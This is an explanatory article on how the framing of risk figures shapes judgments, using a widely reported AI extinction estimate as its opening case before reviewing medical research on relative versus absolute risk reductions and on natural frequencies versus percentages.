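# How the framing of AI risk estimates shapes public and policymaker judgments

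## What does it mean to frame a risk figure?

To frame a risk figure is to choose how to present it. A writer can express the same chance of harm as a percentage or as one chance in some number, and can give it for a single year or for a century. The writer can also describe the benefit of a safety measure as a proportion ("cut by half") or as a difference ("five percentage points lower"). Psychologists and medical researchers have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly using treatments and screening tests. Anyone who estimates the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) faces the same choices.

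A much-quoted number of this kind dates from September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that night. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he agreed with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one. A Sky News report carried by Gaydio noted that he had also written that the risk from present models is low;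 he was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. The figure reached millions of people within days, and the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty.

### One estimate in several forms

Hubinger gave a lower bound, "more than 10%", so the best guess behind it could be 11% or 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the risk is exactly 10% over ten years. We can also state that risk as 1 in 10, as odds of nine to one against, or as a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone in that period.

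Turning it into a yearly figure takes a little more work. The 10% is a cumulative risk, the chance that the harm occurs at least once over a stated period. An annual risk is the chance that it occurs in a given year, if it has not occurred before. If the annual risk *r* is the same every year, humanity gets through the decade with probability (1 − *r*)^10, so that

1 − (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.10, and *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105.

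The result is about 1.05% a year, or roughly 1 in 95. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low. The error grows with the risk. A 50% risk over a decade corresponds to 6.7% a year, not 5%. Assuming a constant risk is a bigger problem than this error, since someone who thinks present models are safe but future ones may not be must place most of the danger in the later years.

The lower bound also needs care when "more than 10%" is rewritten as "more than 1 in 10", because a larger risk then has a smaller second number (1 in 5 is a larger risk than 1 in 10). Some retellings dropped "more than", including the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

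### What a bare number omits

A reader who sees only "10%", "1 in 10" or "1.05% a year" cannot tell what outcome the figure refers to, who estimated it, or under what conditions it holds. The first two figures also omit the time period. The third gives an annual rate but no start or end date, so the reader cannot tell whether it applies for ten years or indefinitely.

Nathan Lambert, who is sceptical of extinction estimates in general, credits Hubinger in the newsletter Interconnects with saying which outcome his estimate covers, and complains that people who talk about "existential risk" often mean very different things by it. People also differ in what they mean by p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while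 others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. In the week of Hubinger's post, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several well-known estimates together, including two that cover different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given 25% for things going "really, really badly". Extinction is only one way things could go really badly, so anyone who gives 25% to the broad outcome must give extinction 25% or less, and could consistently give it 1%.

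The Axios list gives no time period for either of those two figures, so they are hard to compare with Hubinger's, which covers a decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, makes a comparison of this sort when she describes a 10% answer from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers as close to Hubinger's figure. The survey answer concerned humanity losing control of advanced AI systems, and she gives no time limit for it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at some point in the future at 10% may well put the chance by 2036 much lower, and would then disagree with Hubinger despite giving a similar number.

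The conditions are harder to recover, because people who give such figures often don't state them. Hubinger's sentence contains none, but Maxwell reported a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", which changes the claim considerably. Maxwell's wording implies that good safeguards might remove the risk, whereas on a plain reading of Hubinger's sentence, 10% is the risk that remains after he has allowed for whatever safeguards he expects people to build. The figure also depends on whether someone builds superintelligence at all. If a forecaster thinks that has a 50% chance of happening within the decade, and that extinction would follow in 20% of such cases (and never otherwise), the overall figure is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. A forecaster who is certain that superintelligence is coming and gives extinction a 10% chance once it exists arrives at the same total. The two would disagree about a good deal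 of policy, such as how much a ban on building superintelligence would achieve. Hubinger also didn't spell out how AI would cause the deaths, as GDN Online pointed out, so a reader could not infer the conditions from a mechanism.

In November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel summarised the view of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if the current trajectory continues without slowing down. The wording makes clear that this is the chance of such a system existing, not of it doing harm.

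Framing a risk figure also means indicating whose estimate it is. Hubinger wrote "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone, then "I personally" in the next sentence when giving the 10% figure. In a PBS NewsHour conversation broadcast by TPT, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar merged the two, paraphrasing the post as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which made a personal estimate sound like an institutional one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* was more careful and described the figure as a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Anthropic's own prospectus for investors warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This warning states a possibility in the company's name, so it is closer to Hubinger's "we" statement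 than to his 10% estimate.

### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing among the changes described so far. In the first, equivalence framing, the information stays the same and only its form changes, as when 10% becomes 1 in 10. The classic demonstration is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme was safe and the other was a gamble. Some participants read that the safe programme would save 200 people, and others read that 400 people would die under it. The two descriptions are equivalent, yet most people chose the safe programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

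Emphasis framing means selecting different information. A headline about the 10% and a headline about the low risk from present models would both be faithful to Hubinger but would give readers quite different impressions. Axios restates the figure in an equivalent form, "one-in-10", but attributes it to an imaginary head of safety at Boeing, who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has that chance of ending in catastrophe. The analogy applies to AI the standards of civil aviation, an industry with a long record of flights and accidents. Just before the analogy, the article gives the opposite emphasis, saying that within AI laboratories a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

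The distinction matters when judging whether a reader has made a mistake. If someone supports a regulation when the risk is given as "10%" and opposes it when the risk is given as "1 in 10", with everything else the same, the format itself influenced at least one of the two responses. Someone who changes their mind after reading the Boeing comparison may have reacted to the wording, or may have thought for the first time about what level of risk society accepts elsewhere, which is not obviously a mistake.

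It is not always easy to tell whether two forms of a risk figure are equivalent. For example, a 10% risk per decade and a 1.05% risk per year are equivalent only if the annual risk is constant. A forecaster who publishes the yearly figure without that assumption has changed the content as well as the form.

### Asking for a number and showing one

A risk estimate has both an elicitation format and a presentation format. The elicitation format is how a respondent gives a probability, such as through a text box, a slider or a "1 in X" blank. The presentation format is how a reader later sees the figure. The two can differ. For example, experts in a survey might answer with a slider, an analyst might report their median answer as a percentage, and a newspaper might print that figure as "1 in X".

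The elicitation format hardly matters for the main result of a drug trial, because the investigators count deaths or strokes and don't have to ask anyone for a probability. An extinction estimate has no such count behind it, so the format may influence the number itself, before any editor chooses how to print it. Unusually, Hubinger volunteered his figure in a social media post and chose its form himself, including the lower bound, whereas a respondent facing a slider has to settle on a single point.

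### Describing a reduction in risk

So far there has been one number, the risk. Claims about safety involve two, the risk with a safety measure and the risk without it. Medicine has standard terms for comparing them.

The starting point is the baseline risk, the chance of the harm before, or without, the measure under assessment. In a clinical trial the best estimate of it is the rate of events in the control group, according to the glossary in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*. Write *p*₀ for the baseline risk and *p*₁ for the risk with the measure in place. Then:

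- Absolute risk reduction = *p*₀ − *p*₁, in percentage points.
- Relative risk reduction = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *p*₀, the absolute reduction as a share of the baseline.
- Number needed to treat = 1 / (*p*₀ − *p*₁), the number of cases that must receive the measure to prevent one harm.

The absolute reduction in risk equals the relative reduction multiplied by the baseline risk, so the same relative reduction produces a larger absolute reduction when the baseline is high. For example, a measure that halves the risk lowers a 10% risk by 5 percentage points, but lowers a 0.1% risk by only 0.05 percentage points.

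| | Baseline 10% | Baseline 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the measure | 5% | 0.05% |
| Relative risk reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 5 points | 0.05 points |
| Number needed to treat | 20 | 2,000 |

Someone who hears only that the measure "cuts the risk by half" cannot tell these columns apart, although the benefit per case is a hundred times larger in the left one. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, give a medical version with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. They put the relative reduction in heart attacks, strokes and similar events at about 20% across a wide range of patients. For a patient with a ten-year risk of 1%, that means 0.2 points and a number needed to treat of 500. At a ten-year risk of 20% it means 4 points and a number needed to treat of 25. (They write that the drug reduces the first patient's risk "by 0.2%", which a reader could easily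 take for a relative reduction. "Percentage points" avoids the ambiguity.)

Relative and absolute risk reductions are equivalent frames only when the baseline is also given, because a reader can then calculate either one from the other. Without the baseline, "halved" and "5 points lower" give different information, and choosing between them is closer to emphasis framing.

Each of these quantities also needs a stated time period. *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, an article on heart and kidney trials, ties both the absolute reduction and the number needed to treat to a specified time point, and warns against simply subtracting annualised rates. It also warns that cutting the rate of events by a given percentage does not cut cumulative risk by the same percentage. The difference is negligible for small risks but not for large ones. For example, if a constant annual risk produces a 50%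 risk over ten years, halving the annual risk lowers the ten-year risk to about 29%, not 25%.

These terms are hard to apply to AI extinction because the baseline is unclear. A baseline is the risk without the measure, but Hubinger's 10% may already include his expectations about future safety research and regulation. If it does, one cannot assume that a proposed safety rule halves the risk and credit it with a reduction of 5 percentage points, because the 10% may already reflect part of the rule's effect.

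### Measured rates and personal probabilities

A second difficulty is what kind of number a risk figure is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* expresses risk as the number of times an outcome occurs divided by the total number of outcomes. Some AI risks fit this definition well. Suppose a company runs a coding assistant through 100,000 tasks and it deletes a file it should have kept in 100 of them. The failure rate is 0.1%. If the tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.08% to 0.12%, and more tasks would narrow it. Another team can repeat the count. People can still argue about the reference class (the set of cases to which the figure refers), such as whether the test tasks resemble what customers ask for, and about what should count as a failure, but they have actual tasks and results to examine.

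No comparable count exists for human extinction from AI, which has never happened and could happen only once. The years without it are weak evidence about superintelligence, because the AI systems in use during those years were of a different kind. Hubinger's 10% is instead a personal probability, or degree of belief. One way to interpret it is that he considers extinction within the decade more likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

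Critics think such numbers should stay private. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when journalists and the public hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title, they assume both expertise and evidence. He contrasts this with COVID, where epidemiologists could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks. On the evidence, he is right that the figure is not based on an observed frequency. Scribner reports that Hinton, who has offered his own estimate, told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Gold's conclusion that one can warn people perfectly well without a number is more doubtful, because "a serious risk" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in two, and a listener cannot tell which. Gold himself allows that subjective probabilities help people compare and revise their beliefs. They also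 commit the speaker to some consistency, since a person who says "more than 10% within a decade" cannot also hold that the risk over the century is 5%. His objection is strongest when a figure is given without explanation and readers may take it for a measurement.

The number needed to treat is easier to interpret for the coding assistant's failure rate than for the extinction estimate. A safeguard that halves the assistant's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% has to run on 2,000 tasks, on average, to prevent one lost file. A company that handles ten million tasks a day would prevent about 5,000 losses daily, so a safeguard with a large number needed to treat can still have a large overall benefit. Halving a 10% extinction risk gives a number needed to treat of 20, but the 20 could only refer to planets like this one, each adopting the measure for a decade. The absolute reduction of 5 percentage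 points is still meaningful, but only as the difference between two of the forecaster's own judgments.

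## Why does a relative risk reduction persuade more than an absolute one?

For more than thirty years, researchers have shown people the same trial result in different forms and recorded how they respond. In most of these experiments, a treatment looks better, and more people want it, when the result reads "cuts the risk by half" than when it reads "lowers the risk by five percentage points". The reasons for this effect are less settled than the effect itself, as is the common assumption that the more persuasive figure must be the misleading one.

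### The pooled evidence

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, by Elie Akl and colleagues, is a 2011 systematic review published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 35 studies, which made 83 comparisons between formats. The reviewers accepted both randomised and non-randomised controlled studies, and their search ended in October 2007. The participants were health professionals and members of the public, with no policymakers among them. The review compared relative risk reduction, absolute risk reduction and number needed to treat with one another, and made one other comparison, between frequencies and percentages.

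The studies used different scales, so the reviewers converted the results to standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.66 means the average person who saw one format scored higher than about 75% of those who saw the other. In the table, positive values favour the first format in each row, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

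| | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative vs absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction vs number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction vs number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

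It is well established that relative risk reductions persuade people more than absolute ones. It is less certain that people perceive them as larger, because the confidence interval for that difference almost reaches zero. The data can't establish whether people understand one format better than the other. That comparison used only three studies, according to *"Official": it does matter how risk statistics are presented*, a commentary from Understanding Uncertainty, a Cambridge University project on public understanding of risk.

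The bottom row shows that people thought the benefit was considerably larger when they saw an absolute reduction than when they saw a number needed to treat, but they were no more inclined to accept the treatment. This may be entirely because different studies contributed to different columns. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a figure persuades people only by making the benefit look bigger.

The reviewers rated the overall quality of the evidence as moderate under GRADE, a standard system for judging how much confidence a body of research deserves. They marked it down because results varied between studies, the studies measured substitutes for the outcomes that matter, or both. Participants rated treatments or said what they would choose, but no comparison measured what they went on to do.

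An earlier review, *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference* (2003), suggests that this gap could matter. Framing effects were still evident in studies that were of good quality or examined actual decisions, but they were less convincing than across all the studies. The Cochrane reviewers, by contrast, got consistent results for persuasiveness when they kept only the high-quality comparisons. If the effect does shrink, this is more likely because real decisions differ from hypothetical ones than because of study quality, though the 2003 result doesn't separate good-quality studies from studies of actual decisions.

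The size of the effect also depends on how researchers phrase the figures. *A meta-analysis of the effects of presenting treatment benefits in different formats* (Covey, 2007) pooled 31 experiments from 24 articles. Relative reductions again produced more favourable evaluations than either alternative, but the effect varied considerably across studies. It looked smaller among physicians until Covey accounted for other features of the study designs. The particular wordings of the relative and absolute reductions explained much of the variation, so a single average is a poor guide to the effect of any one sentence.

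*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent review, covering 101 studies of how people respond to differences between probabilities. It is part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a project on presenting health data to people without medical training. In 14 of 17 findings, presenting a relative reduction produced stronger intentions to act than presenting the risks before and after treatment or the difference between them. The other three showed no statistically significant difference. Number needed to treat produced weaker intentions than other formats in six of seven findings. Benda and colleagues call the evidence for both effects strong. They also call the evidence on perceived effectiveness strong, although only two findings support it. Because so few studies track behaviour, they group it with intentions,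 so the main weakness of the 2011 review remains.

### Two experiments in detail

In a 1993 experiment, 470 patients waiting for appointments at a general medicine clinic answered a questionnaire about two equally effective medicines for a hypothetical serious disease. The questionnaire stated the benefit of one medicine in relative terms and the benefit of the other in absolute terms. The medicine with the relative figure was chosen by 57% of patients, and the one with the absolute figure by 15%. Fewer than one in six said they had no preference. The preference for the relative figure held across a wide range of ages and levels of education. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 28% of patients in this experiment correctly identified the absolute benefit when they had both the baseline risk and the relative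 reduction.

Patients seldom have to compare two medicines side by side in practice. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) instead gave each participant one figure and one decision. They recruited 2,978 people online, mostly from North America and Norway, and asked them to imagine that a doctor had offered them a daily statin pill for high cholesterol, at a cost of $50 a month. Before seeing any figures on effectiveness, participants rated how bad it would be to develop heart disease, to pay for the pills and to take one every day. The researchers subtracted the second and third ratings from the first to score how much each person stood to gain, judged by that person's own values.

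Participants then saw one of six descriptions of the same effect. The ten-year risk of heart disease was 6% without statins, and statins reduced it by 30% in relative terms, to 4.2%. This is an absolute reduction of 1.8 percentage points, or a number needed to treat of about 56. Among participants who saw the relative reduction, 74% decided to take statins, compared with 51% to 56% across the five groups that saw absolute formats.

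Personal values affected the decision, but the format mattered about as much. At the lower quartile of the value score, the researchers' model predicts that 66% would accept statins after seeing the relative figure and 46% after seeing an absolute one. At the upper quartile, it predicts 84% and 63%. A person with relatively little to gain who saw "30%" was therefore about as likely to accept as someone with much more to gain who saw an absolute format. The trial recruited only about 500 people per format instead of the planned 750 to 800, but that is easily enough to detect a gap of 20 points. More serious limitations are that the sample was unusually well educated, with 63% reporting at least 17 years of education, and that participants did not have to buy or take the pills.

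### Why the relative figure has more force

One explanation is that readers ignore the baseline risk. In the 1993 experiment, patients' answers to further questions suggested that they had ignored the underlying risk of disease and in effect treated it as 100%. Someone who assumes this will read a 50% relative reduction as helping 50 of every 100 patients.

Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, observed this error directly. They gave 101 Brazilian dentists a scenario in which 4% of patients with gum disease would lose several teeth if untreated. Treatment reduced that risk by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics added. The correct answers were therefore one and two patients spared in every 100, but the most common answers among dentists who saw the relative reductions were 25 and 50. Many dentists didn't apply the 4% baseline even though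 the questionnaire stated it, so a missing baseline can't have been the only problem.

Many dentists who saw absolute numbers made a different mistake. They read that 3 patients in 100 would lose several teeth with treatment, or 2 with antibiotics, and answered that 97 or 98 patients would benefit. They had counted everyone who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway. This may be why dentists shown absolute numbers rated the treatment as more effective than those shown relative numbers did, contrary to the usual result.

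The two groups didn't differ significantly in how strongly they would recommend antibiotics, but the trial was small, so this is weak evidence against a persuasive effect. The group shown the relative reduction averaged about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, with a rough 95% interval from 0.4 points lower to 2 points higher. The top of that range is about as large as Cochrane's pooled effect.

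A different experiment makes it doubtful that people generally assume a baseline of 100%. In March 2019, Farmer and colleagues worked with the BBC to publish two versions of a news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a modest decline in memory and thinking. One version reported that eating more mushrooms was linked to a 50% lower chance of the condition. The other reported a fall from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. The website assigned readers to a version at random, where their browsers allowed it, and 1,093 readers completed a survey. When 189 readers of the relative version estimated the two absolute risks, their median answers were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the actual 19 and 9. If they had assumed a baseline of 100%, they would have answered 100 and 50.

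Individual guesses were poor, however. The average error for the higher risk was 16 points, compared with under 6 among people recalling the figure from the absolute version, and 97% of the estimates were wrong. Recalling a number is easier than inferring one, but readers of the relative version had no such figure to recall. The researchers think the errors cancelled out, and warn that this might not happen with a rare disease. Being asked for the baseline may also have helped. People may be able to supply a sensible one when asked, yet not think of it when deciding whether a treatment sounds good.

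Another possible explanation is that the relative figure is a bigger number. In the statin trial the figures were 30 and 1.8, a ratio of nearly 17 to 1. The ratio grows as the baseline risk falls. Consistent with this, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient decision aids, notes that relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones, particularly when baseline risks are small. But readers who ignore the baseline would produce the same pattern, because a reader who assumes it is 100% is further from the truth when the real risk is low. An experiment that only swaps "30%" for "1.8 points" cannot separate the two explanations.

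Benda and colleagues review some experiments that come closer to separating the effect of the numeral's size from the effect of missing context. Two studies expressed rates of side effects per 100 or per 1,000 people, which changes the size of the numeral but not the risk. In one, people worried less about rare side effects when the denominator was 100, but in the other the denominator made no difference. The evidence from graphics is stronger. Some studies showed only the people affected, such as ten coloured figures next to five, while others also showed the unaffected people around them. Participants saw a larger benefit when the unaffected people were missing, although the counts were the same. Ten figures next to five look like a halving, and without the unaffected people it is hard to see how small a share of the group benefits. This supports the idea that omitting context matters regardless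 of the numeral's size.

A larger number doesn't always make a benefit seem larger. The number needed to treat in the statin trial was 56, which is bigger than 30, but people generally see a smaller benefit in that format. Many may ignore the number. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a 2023 review, summarises earlier work in which 80% of participants agreed that a medication was beneficial regardless of its number needed to treat.

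A third possible explanation is that absolute reductions often contain small decimals. The same 2023 review reports that people find a number like 30 easier to comprehend than 29.6, and Benda and colleagues found weak evidence that round figures produce stronger intentions. Neither result shows that decimals cause the gap between relative and absolute formats, and the gap also appears without them. *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias* (Perneger and Agoritsas, 2011) reports a large gap using absolute risks of 4% and 6%.

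None of these explanations accounts for the effect of wording that Covey found. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (2008) gives an example from a study in which patients with high blood pressure would rarely have refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction. Refusals rose to 23% with an absolute reduction, 32% with a number needed to treat and 56% with the patient's own probability of benefiting. In the simplest case, that probability is the same number as the absolute reduction. But "your risk falls by three percentage points" draws attention to the fall, while "you have a 3% chance of benefiting" reminds patients that the drug will probably do nothing for them.

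### Does more persuasive mean misleading?

If 74% of people accept a treatment after seeing one format and 52% after seeing another, at least some of them are responding to the format. The percentages alone don't show which group is closer to a sound decision. Absolute figures might lead people to dismiss a benefit worth having. Calling the relative figure misleading requires a standard for judging the responses.

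Perneger and Agoritsas compared each framing with the answers of fully informed readers. They posted a hypothetical trial to doctors and recently hospitalised patients, and 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients replied. In the trial, a new drug lowered mortality from the old drug's 6% to 4% but had more side effects. Respondents saw the result as survival (96% against 94%), as mortality (4% against 6%), as a relative reduction in mortality of one third, or in all three ways together. Among patients, 52% rated the new drug as more effective when they saw survival, 67% when they saw mortality, 89% when they saw the relative reduction and 71% when they saw all three. Doctors gave similar answers.

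Mortality rates were the least biased format when judged against the fully informed group. The relative reduction produced far too many favourable ratings, with odds more than four times as high, and survival rates produced too few. The absolute format isn't neutral in itself, because patients' ratings differed by 15 points between two absolute versions of the same result.

The result that Perneger and Agoritsas call framing bias can also be read as improved comprehension. A drug that lowers mortality from 6% to 4% *is* more effective than the old one, at least if the difference isn't due to chance. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the same trial as evidence that a relative reduction helps people pick the better option. Both readings are defensible, because "effective" can mean "better than the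 old drug by any amount" or "better by enough to matter". The relative figure is adequate for the first meaning, but readers need the absolute figures to judge the second. The fully informed group is therefore the more sensible standard for that second meaning.

Carling's trial provides a different standard, the participant's own values. People whose values gave them more to gain were still more likely to accept under the relative format, but the format raised acceptance at every level of the value score. This shows that the format has a strong effect, but it doesn't identify the correct level of acceptance. Cochrane's reviewers considered it uncertain whether relative reductions help people decide in line with their own values, and said the format could lead to misinterpretation.

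Relative figures alone can't show whether a treatment does more good than harm, because they can't be added or subtracted across harms with different baselines. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1% and raises the risk of an equally serious bleed from 10% to 12%. For every 100 patients, it prevents one stroke and causes two bleeds. Yet the drug sounds beneficial when it is described as halving the risk of a stroke and raising the risk of a bleed by only a fifth.

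Mixing relative and absolute formats distorts judgments more. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, surveyed 952 adults in Michigan about a medicine for a bone disease that also raised the risk of breast cancer. Respondents' willingness to recommend it to a friend fell further when the survey gave the added cancer risk in relative terms. Anyone who states benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms can therefore sway the decision using only accurate numbers.

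### The case for relative measures

A relative reduction also carries information that an absolute reduction lacks. If a treatment removes about the same share of the risk in every group of patients, as Root and Smeeth reported for statins, one relative figure describes its effect on all of them. When baseline risks differ, an effect can't be constant on both scales, because the same absolute reduction is a smaller share of a higher baseline. Andersen (2021) points out in *Absolute vs. relative effects* that conclusions about whether a treatment works differently in different subgroups therefore depend on the scale researchers use.

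In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) compared how stable the two scales are in practice, using 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews. For each meta-analysis they calculated I², the percentage of variation in results that comes from real differences between studies instead of chance. I² was more than one percentage point higher for absolute differences than for relative measures in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and more than one point lower in only 10% to 15%.

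Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele challenged earlier claims of this kind in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, arguing that statistical tests may simply detect variation more readily on the absolute scale. Their objection applies at least in part to this comparison too, because I² is closely related to those tests. Zhao and colleagues offer their results as supporting evidence, not proof. Relative effects seem more stable on average, but a particular treatment may be an exception.

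*Relative risk reduction* (2022) criticises the use of relative reductions to describe COVID-19 vaccines and argues that a consistent measure isn't useful unless it captures the size of the effect. The criticism is fair if people hear "90% effective" and imagine that 90 of every 100 vaccinated people avoided an infection they would otherwise have had. But the absolute reduction in a vaccine trial depends heavily on how much virus was circulating. If 1% of the unvaccinated group caught the disease during a trial and the vaccine prevented 90% of cases, the absolute reduction was 0.9 percentage points. If 20% of unvaccinated people would catch it in a later wave, the same vaccine would lower the risk by 18 points, so the trial's 0.9-point figure would badly mislead someone deciding whether to get vaccinated before that wave.

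The same reasoning applies to a safeguard on an AI system. If it halves failures in testing and works equally well on a customer's tasks, the customer can use that relative figure to estimate the benefit, even if their own failure rate differs from the test rate.

A small absolute reduction can also understate the value of a precaution. Farmer and colleagues mention seatbelts. The chance of a serious crash on any one trip is tiny, but the harm is severe and buckling up takes almost no effort, so a relative figure may be more useful.

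### Giving the baseline and both measures

The usual recommendation is therefore to give the relative reduction together with the baseline risk. The relative reduction can be applied, with some caution, to people whose baselines differ from those in the trial. Multiplying it by the baseline of the person deciding gives an absolute reduction, which they can compare with costs and side effects. In training slides for its reviewers, Cochrane (2022) describes relative risk as less variable across populations but warns that it "can mean a very big or very small change", and recommends the risk difference as the easiest measure to communicate.

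Reports should state the absolute benefit along with the baseline, because many readers can't work it out themselves. Only 28% of the patients in the 1993 experiment calculated it from the baseline, and most of the Brazilian dentists also failed. Benda and colleagues, in Part 1 of their review, advise against making readers calculate. For Carling's statin example, a complete statement would be: "Over ten years, 6% of people like you would develop heart disease without the drug and 4.2% with it. That is 1.8 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 30%."

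It is unclear whether the relative figure still has an extra effect in such a sentence. Perneger and Agoritsas found that people who saw all the formats responded much like those who saw mortality rates alone, which suggests that the absolute figures offset the effect of the relative one. They recommend presenting several formats together. In Part 2, however, Benda and colleagues cite a high-credibility finding that adding a relative reduction to the risks before and after treatment made the treatment seem more effective. Even if some effect remains, a reader with all the figures can check that impression against the absolute benefit.

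## Are frequencies better understood than percentages?

A baseline risk can be written as "6%" or as "6 of 100 people", and guides to risk communication often recommend the count. The best evidence for that advice comes from problems about medical tests, in which a reader has to combine several numbers. When there is only one number to read, counts lose most of their advantage and can make the same risk seem more frightening.

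### A screening test worked twice

Suppose 1% of women in some age group have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer?

The 80% and the 9.6% are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given that another is true. The question asks for a third conditional probability, which runs the other way, from the test result to the disease. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

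P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%.

Many people expect an answer nearer 80%. To get the right one, they have to work out that 99% of the women are healthy, then weight each test figure by the size of the group it applies to.

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the version in natural frequencies, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage devised. Of 10,000 women screened, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of them get a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also get one. So 80 + 950 = 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them have cancer. The answer is again about 7.8%, but the reader needs only one addition and one division to find it.

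The second version is easier because its writer has already done the multiplication. The 80 and the 950 come from the same 10,000 women, so the reader can add them, and both already reflect how rare the disease is. Replacing "%" with "in 100" would not achieve this. If the problem said that 1 in 100 women has cancer, that 80 in 100 women with cancer test positive and that 96 in 1,000 women without it do, every figure would be a frequency, but the reader would still need Bayes' theorem. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes two experiments that support this point. In both, it made no difference whether percentages referred to one person's chance or to a share of a group, although a later reanalysis of one data set found fewer correct answers when the problem focused on an individual.

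### How much natural frequencies help

In a Cochrane review, people understood natural frequencies better than percentages by an estimated 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). All the studies behind this estimate concerned diagnostic or screening tests. The difference is about as large as the persuasive advantage of relative over absolute reductions.

Most participants still get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong when the information is given as natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report the averages from a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs. On average, 4% of participants solved the problems when the information came as probabilities, compared with 24% when it came as natural frequencies. An earlier conference report on the project, *When, Why,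 and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), analysed 90 effects from 30 papers and found that natural frequencies helped less when both versions came with a diagram.

Professionals reason more accurately with natural frequencies than with probabilities, though the size of the gain varies. According to *Communicating study results to our patients*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that 1 of 24 physicians answered correctly when given probabilities and 16 of 24 when given natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a larger experiment on business problems, in which natural frequencies raised the share of correct responses from 19.7% to 38.8%.

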